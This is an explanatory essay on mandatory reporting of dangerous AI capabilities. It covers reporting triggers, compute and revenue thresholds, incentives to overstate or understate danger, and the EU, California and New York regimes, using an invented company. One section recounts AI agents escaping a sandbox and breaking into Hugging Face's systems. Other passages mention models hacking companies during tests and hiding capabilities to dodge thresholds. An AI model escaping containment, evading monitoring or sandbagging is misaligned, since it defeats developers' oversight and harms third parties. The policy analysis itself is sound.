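# Mandatory Reporting of Dangerous AI Capabilities: Triggers, Incentives and Overstated Reports

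## What a capability report is and how it can be overstated

Mandatory reporting of dangerous AI capabilities requires the developer of an advanced AI model to tell a government agency when the model can, or may be able to, do something that threatens public safety. The usual example is helping a person make a biological weapon, and another is breaking into computer networks without human direction. A few laws and several bills contain such requirements. They are meant to provide early warning, and they rely heavily on the developer's account because the developer owns the model and runs most of the tests.

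Merrow, an invented company, has 300 employees and competes with firms many times its size. Before releasing a new model, it recruits 40 people with a little laboratory training and gives them a written planning task, a harmless stand-in for one step in making a pathogen. Twenty use the model and a search engine, and the other twenty use only the search engine. Nine people in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with five in the second. The gap of 20 percentage points looks alarming, but with groups this small a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points in favour of the search engine alone to about 49 points in favour of the model. The model may be useless for the task or may nearly triple a novice's chance of success.

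The law that covers Merrow is also invented. It requires a report within seven days of a finding that a model "may substantially assist" a non-expert with a biological weapon, and it fines companies that don't report. Merrow's chief scientist wants to run a bigger trial, which would take two months. Its lawyer wants to file now. Its head of policy points out that the agency is drafting rules for models that anyone can download, the kind that Merrow's cheapest rival publishes, and that a frightening report now could influence those rules in Merrow's favor.

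### Capability reports and incident reports

Merrow's product is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition based on what the most advanced models can do, so the standard rises as models improve.

Merrow's trial is a capability evaluation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dangerous capability evaluation as a test of whether a system is approaching or passing a threshold that makes severe harm possible. Many such tests give the model a task. A trial with human participants measures uplift, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than with the tools they already had. Both kinds of result depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing effort testers use to bring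 out what a model can do.

The threshold is often a matter of judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which companies set out their own danger thresholds, scored one company at 0% for numerical thresholds. That company wrote that no fixed set of metrics would suffice and that it decides "through a process of expert deliberation". Two honest panels using such a process could reach different conclusions about Merrow's 40 volunteers.

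A capability report is a notice that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not any harm has occurred. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that drew on interviews with 66 experts, gives an example in which a company finds, partway through training, that its model can detect and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The company tells a government coordinator, who passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and CISA verifies the evaluation before anyone acts on it. This case is easy because the capability is clear and CISA can check it.

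An incident report concerns an event. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count both events that caused harm and near misses as incidents. They treat a hazard as a condition of the system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense.

The difference between an incident and a capability matters to anyone who has to check a report. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its AI agents had escaped internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, as CNA recounted in September. An incident like that has a date and a victim, and outsiders can compare the developer's account with the victim's, whereas Merrow has only a spreadsheet. One test can still produce both kinds of report. CNA also noted that Anthropic's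 Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Those break-ins were incidents, but they also demonstrated a capability, the skill that made them possible.

A reporting law also has to set a coverage threshold and a reporting trigger, which public discussion tends to confuse. The coverage threshold decides which developers or models the law applies to. The reporting trigger is the fact or finding that obliges a covered developer to file. A US House bill of June 2026 separates the two. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would determine which models the duty covers and would separately develop the reporting thresholds, in consultation with developers and other experts. Koessler and colleagues give a reason for the separation. The computing power used in training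 suits a first filter because it is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a poor proxy for risk, and capabilities are a better one. A higher coverage threshold might exempt Merrow from the law altogether, while a higher trigger would leave the company covered but excuse it from reporting this one result.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Every filing decision has one of four outcomes. If the model has the dangerous capability, the developer either reports it or misses it. If the model lacks the capability, a report is a false alarm and not reporting is correct.

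Suppose an agency sets a test score as the trigger, and every developer files a report when its model reaches that score. Of 1,000 test results, 50 come from models with the capability and 950 from models without it. The dangerous models average 60 points and the harmless ones 40, and chance spreads the scores in each group along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. These figures are invented to illustrate the tradeoff between missing dangerous models and reporting harmless ones.

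| Trigger | Danger reported | Danger missed | False alarm | Correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 25 | 25 | 22 | 928 |
| 50 points | 42 | 8 | 151 | 799 |
| 40 points | 49 | 1 | 475 | 475 |

Lowering the trigger from 60 to 50 catches 17 more dangerous models but adds 129 false alarms. Lowering it again to 40 catches 7 more but adds 324 false alarms, and fewer than one report in ten is then true. The tradeoff worsens because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones, and each reduction moves the trigger closer to the scores that most harmless models get. A more precise test can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, which moving the trigger cannot do. If better methods halved the scatter in scores, a trigger at 50 would catch 49 of the 50 dangerous models with only 22 false alarms.

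Late reports and low reporting thresholds can both cause problems. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* argues that defenders can prepare only while hostile actors either do not know about a capability or cannot get hold of it, so a report is worth little once those actors know about the capability and can obtain it. Drawing on a review of nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can flood a reporting system with material of doubtful use.

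False alarms can also influence policy. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented capabilities for cyberattack, Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objected that a response based on restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and neglects repairing vulnerable systems. The objection holds even if the claim about Mythos was accurate, and if it was inaccurate, such a response would do the same harm without improving safety. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too slowly and acting without robust technical understanding, according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

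Whether a report is a false alarm depends partly on its wording. If Merrow reports that its model gives novices substantial help, and the model does not, the report is wrong. But after a trial with 40 volunteers, Merrow could truthfully report that it cannot rule out substantial help, even if a trial of 400 would rule it out.

### Why a developer might file an unfounded report

Suppose Merrow files the report with the stronger wording, and a larger trial later finds no uplift. That same report could have come about in any of four ways.

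Merrow may have honestly mistaken a chance result for a real one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends large enough groups of participants, enough scenarios to sample the danger properly, and checks for models that hide what they can do. Most of its advice guards against underestimates, but small samples can also produce overestimates. Better testing is the remedy for honest errors, and a fine would do little except discourage future reports.

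Or Merrow may have acted as a precaution. Its scientists thought uplift was unlikely, but not unlikely enough to ignore. A company makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as past a danger threshold because it cannot rule the danger out. Good practice partly encourages this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they set their alarms to go off before the real threshold, leaving a safety buffer. A developer who follows that advice will sometimes raise an alarm before the danger exists. An agency needs such a developer to state its doubt frankly and give a date for the next test.

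In a third scenario, the scientists saw no sign of a dangerous capability in the results, but the lawyer filed a report anyway because the company could be fined for not reporting but not for filing a weak report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* predicts this defensive over-reporting wherever definitions are vague, since companies "will want to avoid liability for non-reporting", and many of its interviewees independently called the current definitions too vague. This is a forecast by people who know the field, and no count of actual filings supports it. The natural remedies are a clearer trigger and some protection for a developer who reasonably decides not to report.

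The last possibility is that the head of policy won the argument. Strategic overstatement means claiming more danger than the evidence supports to gain from the regulatory response, and it does not require any false statements. Merrow could report nine successes out of twenty and leave out the comparison group. It could try five ways of prompting the model and describe only the one with the most alarming result. It could also wait for the result before deciding how much help counts as "substantial", which is why *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) says evaluators must agree on thresholds at the design stage.

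This kind of omission has already occurred in a voluntary document, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a published account of the model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes how the card recounted an episode from testing without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. The article suggests advertising as a possible motive. The omission alone doesn't establish the motive, because a careless author would leave out the same details as a calculating one. The remedies for strategic overstatement are to remove the reward for it or to audit what the report left out.

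In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos*, Gary Marcus relays a friend's remark that nobody can separate real concern from fear-mongering as a marketing strategy. That seems right for a reader who has only the report, but too pessimistic for one with access to the developer's records, since Merrow's trial plan, raw results and internal messages would look quite different in each of the four histories. The records might also show a mixture of these histories, because the lawyer and the head of policy want the same filing for different reasons, and a precautionary scientist could sign it in good conscience.

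### What a developer stands to gain or lose

Critics of AI companies have named most of the possible gains from a report of danger, usually with public warnings in mind.

- A report can support rules that weigh more heavily on rivals, the hidden goal that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has attributed to Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.
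- It can strengthen the case for a mild national law that pre-empts, or overrides, stricter state laws; CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes an October 2026 draft that would override some state laws, though it would also let the government block dangerous releases.
- It can bring legal protection where the law shields those who file, an arrangement that participants in a workshop suggested as a spur to early disclosure, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records.
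- It can bring publicity, since fear, in the words of Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, is "the ultimate sales pitch".
- It can interest investors, a motive that experts raised in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

The losses are more concrete. A report can delay a release while officials check it. It can also lead to restrictions, which are a real threat. Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA. A report can create liability because it is written proof that the developer knew of a danger. It can also drive away customers, who may prefer a supplier whose model carries no warning.

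The evidence for the gains is weaker than the amount of commentary suggests. Nearly all of it concerns speeches, essays and product announcements, whereas a confidential filing with an agency brings no publicity unless someone announces it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) had already collected claims that talk of existential risk helps companies with public relations, regulation and investment.

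Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects these stories outright. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI at 10% or higher. He also notes that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the claim that the fear is invented, but it is weaker evidence about how a company would write up a borderline trial. A chief executive who sincerely fears AI can still approve a claim that a trial of 40 volunteers does not support, perhaps more readily than one who lacks that fear.

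Outsiders are badly placed to judge capability reports. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and often warn about progress that the government can't see either. That gap is the reason to require reports, but it also makes officials depend on the people who write them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this dependence creates an opening for regulatory capture, in which special interests come to shape what the state does, because lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to companies with a stake in the answer.

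### Silence as the more familiar worry

Most people who write about AI disclosure worry that developers will say too little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. Koessler and colleagues worry that limits on estimated risk would reward artificially low estimates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies share less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, with a score of 32% on risk, and noted that capability results help to sell the product. But a result that shows Merrow's model is dangerous also shows that it is capable, so the commercial reason for keeping quiet about it may be weaker than for, say, a leak of private data.

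Measures against silence can encourage overstatement, and vice versa. A heavier fine for failing to report gives Merrow's lawyer a stronger argument for reporting. A penalty for reports that turn out to be wrong supports the chief scientist's argument for waiting, which would leave the agency uninformed for two months about a model that may nearly triple a novice's chances. Legal protection for those who file would bring out information that companies now have reason to suppress, as the participants in the risk-modelling workshop hoped, but it would also leave filers with little to lose from a weak report.

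Clearer definitions come closest to avoiding the trade-off between over-reporting and under-reporting. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says vagueness leads companies to report too much to avoid liability, and too little when they fear that a report will fall outside the law's protections. A trigger of "a 20-point gain in a trial of at least 200 people" would make it clear that Merrow didn't have to report, since its trial had 40 participants. But it would also give every developer a reason to keep its trials below 200 people.

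## Triggers based on computing power, revenue or official designation

Lawmakers can avoid the argument over Merrow's 40 volunteers by tying duties to facts that an official can check in a company's records, usually the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue. The European Union also lets officials designate a model as risky on their own authority. None of these triggers depends on the developer's opinion of what its model can do.

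### Counting operations

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For a standard language model, two numbers are enough for an estimate: its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its training tokens, which are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That gives the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

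training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose Merrow's model has 400 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens.

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 and the American laws set theirs at 10^26, so the model is well over the EU threshold and at about a third of the American one. Merrow would have to train it on nearly 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B, a real model, is also between the two thresholds. Austria's regulator puts it at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

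The Commission's guidelines also offer a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If Merrow used 16,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and got 40% of the peak, its training run lasted about 66 days. An official who doubts Merrow's figure can compare it with the data-centre bill. Caputo (2025) explains that this appealed to regulators because they could track resources to see which companies were scaling up, and use the "scaling laws" that relate compute to performance to roughly predict what the next model could do.

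Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used for generating artificial training data, for runs that fail and restart, or for learning that continues after release. The Commission's guidelines answer some of these questions with a general rule to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests, or for experiments whose results the developer discards, doesn't count.

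The developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore estimate 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith and conclude that it was below the threshold.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Part of the definition resembles a capability test, since it covers models that show, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security. In practice, the duty to report depended on technical conditions, mainly compute. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biology model could be dangerous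 at a fraction of the size of a general one.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same requirement would have applied to acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and possible self-replication.

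Under the proposal, the developer would not have decided whether or when to file. Merrow would have had to file on a set calendar date if its training run was large enough, so its lawyer couldn't have filed early to be safe, nor could its head of policy have done so to gain an advantage. Both would still have had some influence over the answers, since Merrow ran the tests and would write up the results.

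It is not known how well this would have worked. The bureau had sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and it expected between zero and 15 of them to exceed the rule's thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

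### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, such as model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity, on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test.

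The European Commission's *Article 52* text, as consolidated in July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate their chips well in advance, so under the guidelines they are expected to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the method. Merrow would have reported "3.6 × 10^25" to the Commission months before it recruited its first volunteer.

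A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof and, under the guidelines, should provide evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because in its view a model still poses the risks that its safeguards are meant to reduce. The extra duties continue while officials consider the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves misleading.

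A right of rebuttal gives developers a reason to understate their models' capabilities, whereas the usual worry is that they will exaggerate them. Because the model is already presumed dangerous, the developer can gain only by arguing that it is weaker than its compute suggests. Merrow would be tempted to test its model lazily, with few attempts, poor prompts and no tools, and then present the low scores as the best the model could do. An official who reads a rebuttal should check for this kind of weak elicitation.

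The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, the criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

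Officials can designate a small, dangerous model that a compute threshold misses, but only if they know about it. To find out, they would have to rely on outside testers, the developer's own publications, or rivals with their own motives. A company could in principle get its model designated by boasting about the model's capabilities. It would gain a place on the Commission's published list of systemic-risk models, next to much larger competitors, but would take on the same duties as them. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would have more reason to give officials alarming evidence about the rivals' models than about its own.

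Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about model safety and independent evaluation. The fines give a developer just under the threshold a reason to notify anyway. Officials can handle this defensive over-reporting with very little effort, because the reported figure shows that the model is below the threshold.

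The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

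### Revenue lines in the American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses both compute and revenue as triggers. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

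New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of $100 million in compute costs and explicitly covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn to copy a larger one. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that amendments in March 2026 dropped both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's law. EU and California law would treat Merrow's model very differently.

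| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Merrow's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the strictest duties | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in California | Not covered |
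| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Not covered |

Revenue is hard to fake because tax authorities and investors also look at it. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get below the threshold by moving sales to a sister firm. It could still delay a contract from December to January to stay below the threshold for another year. A company has no reason to inflate its revenue to get into the stricter class, since that would only bring more duties.

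Revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute because it measures how well a company sells. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train the most capable model in the world and avoid being classed as large, at least until the year after its sales took off. The argument for a revenue threshold is that it spares small companies a burden they can't afford, which is a reasonable aim but unrelated to early warning.

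### Staying under the line, or crossing it on purpose

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that because compute can be counted in many ways, companies could be tempted to keep their models just below a threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training practices without any gain in safety. This is a prediction from incentives, but the Commission's rules do leave room for such behavior. A developer near the 10^25 FLOP threshold can choose the lower of two defensible estimates. It might also publish its synthetic training data to lower its total, because compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count.

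A company can also cross a threshold on purpose, at a surprisingly low cost. If its model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, it needs another 2 × 10^24 to reach the European threshold. On the chips in the Merrow example, that takes about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. The company could then say that its model belongs to the same legal class as the market leaders' models, and some companies might think the publicity worth the money.

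But such a company would not have exaggerated anything, because it would have used the compute it reported. Its notice would contain no claim about weapons or hacking that could alarm officials or shape the rules for its rivals. The incentive to cross the line would be stronger if a law gave companies above it something valuable, such as protection from lawsuits. None of the lines in the table currently offers such a benefit, and lawmakers who want to add one should attach it to something more expensive to reach.

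### Dangerous models below the line

Training compute has always been a rough proxy for capability, and it is becoming less accurate, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an assumption for illustration), an ability that first appeared at 10^26 FLOP would be available at 10^25 in about three years and four months. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses models whose abilities would have alarmed the people who set it.

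Distillation is a faster way to get below the compute threshold. Suppose Merrow uses its large model to train a small one with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the large model privately generated a trillion of those tokens, the Commission's rules add the compute used to generate them, at two operations per token for each of the large model's parameters, or another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model doesn't count. The compute figure doesn't indicate how much of the large model's dangerous knowledge the small one inherits, so that has to be measured.

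Companies that modify someone else's model can do even more without having to report it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Merrow's model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that used a hundredth of that to teach the model virology would not itself have to notify the Commission.

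The largest gap in training-compute thresholds is computing done after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many problems when given more time to work on them, and a training total does not include that time. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model. A threshold based on a single model's training would not cover that combination.

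American thresholds also miss foreign models. In TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made this point about the rule proposed in 2024. He thought officials should examine hostile actors' access to AI models from any country.

A fixed computing threshold also covers more harmless models over time, and by 2030 most models above it will be ordinary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

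### Performance, company size or a first filter

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation called for the United States to replace compute thresholds with performance-based ones, which would change as capabilities and risks do. It noted that the government's AI Safety Institute was already recommending that developers assess risk through capabilities. Maldonado, writing for the same center, wants Congress to have a federal body work with industry to develop a performance-based definition.

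This would fix the problem of o1-mini, but whether the law applied at all would depend on the developer's test results, and the developer may be the only one with results before a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties would give companies a reason not to look for those properties. They add that capabilities are hardest to determine during training, which is when some of the risks would arise. Their objection is about companies that avoid finding dangerous capabilities, but relying on developers' results would also help a company that wanted to exaggerate them. If a high score brought regulatory advantages, Merrow could run its tests until it got one.

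They propose regulating companies instead of models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. The approach would also cover dangers that don't depend on a particular model, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts can already treat connected firms as one, and the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

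Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no good answer for dangerous models from companies behind the frontier, a serious gap for anyone who wants early warning of biological risks. Merrow, with 300 employees, would probably spend far less than $1 billion and so would never have to report. A spending threshold also only determines which companies are covered, so lawmakers would still need to define what triggers a report. California has taken a step toward regulating companies as a whole, since a single training run above 10^26 operations brings the developer under rules that also govern how it manages risk across the company.

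Defenders of compute thresholds propose a limited role for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) presents the threshold as a way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to change both the metric and the cutoff value. Koessler and colleagues would likewise use compute only as a first filter.

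A filter makes sense as long as the models it catches face few automatic requirements. If 200 models pass the threshold in 2030 and each produces a short notice every quarter, a small office can read all the notices and send detailed questions about the few models that matter. If each model triggers an outside audit instead, the same threshold would waste a lot of money. Even with light requirements, the filter misses small models, so it needs to be combined with something like the Commission's power of designation, or with a lower threshold for specialised models like the one the American order set for biology.

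Triggers based on compute or revenue leave little room to exaggerate a model's danger because those figures indicate so little about it. Merrow could inflate its compute figure from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25, and no official would think its model more likely to help a novice make a pathogen. To assess that risk, the official has to ask for the trial of 40 volunteers, and Merrow then has the same choices about what to include and leave out.

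## Triggers based on capabilities, risk and incidents

A law that requires developers to report what a model can do has to depend on someone's judgement, and the developer nearly always makes the first one. Legislators have tried several triggers of this kind: a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, an estimate of the risk it poses, a periodic summary of risk, an incident and a near miss. Most texts combine several triggers, and small differences in wording can decide whether a company like Merrow has to file a report.

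### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 does not require reports of dangerous capabilities as such. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities", but amendments merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The amendments also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

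The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

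A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these four events:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results.
- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

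A thief who copies the weights and injures nobody therefore triggers no report.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report can be very short. The codified section on Counsel Stack lists its contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An official who reads only that will struggle to tell a strong case from a weak one. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised annual summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge what companies have been filing.

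Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. This duty comes closer to early warning because it can reveal a danger before release and before anyone is hurt.

The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That wording is not limited to understatement. If the law covered Merrow, a report that gave nine successes out of twenty and left out the comparison group would be hard to defend as reasonable.

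Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does. Any gap in California's definition therefore exists in all three states.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

The breach of July 2026 was an early test of that definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents, which ran on two models, one of them unreleased, exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets.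 Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents had carried it out.

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause makes a report mandatory only if all its conditions hold, so Arnold and Llerena examine them one at a time.

They think the agents may have used "deceptive techniques", since they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information. But deception suggests intent and concealment, and the public reporting in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI could say the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task.

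The clause also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but only on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company, so they think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

They find "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to show. Autonomous hacking skill makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this attack was far from causing 50 deaths. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

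That last condition may be more open than they suggest. California's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. A developer that had thought such an escape unlikely would have to raise its estimate of the risk. But the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase, and a company could argue that the event only revealed an existing risk. An official would therefore have had trouble proving OpenAI wrong whether it filed or stayed silent.

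Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition assumes an investigation comes before the report. A developer often can't tell whether an event shows deception or added risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is supposed to start that investigation. They would require a report whenever an event involves deception or loss of control, but other events could require one too. They would also consider including unexpected events, evidence of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures.

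A mandatory report under the state laws still wouldn't have had to include most of what officials needed to know, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, or how OpenAI noticed the breach. Those details also determine whether an escape shows an impressive capability or just a badly built sandbox, so a company that wanted to exaggerate could leave them out without breaking the rules on content.

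### Serious incidents and model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A trial like Merrow's, which suggests only that harm is possible, doesn't count.

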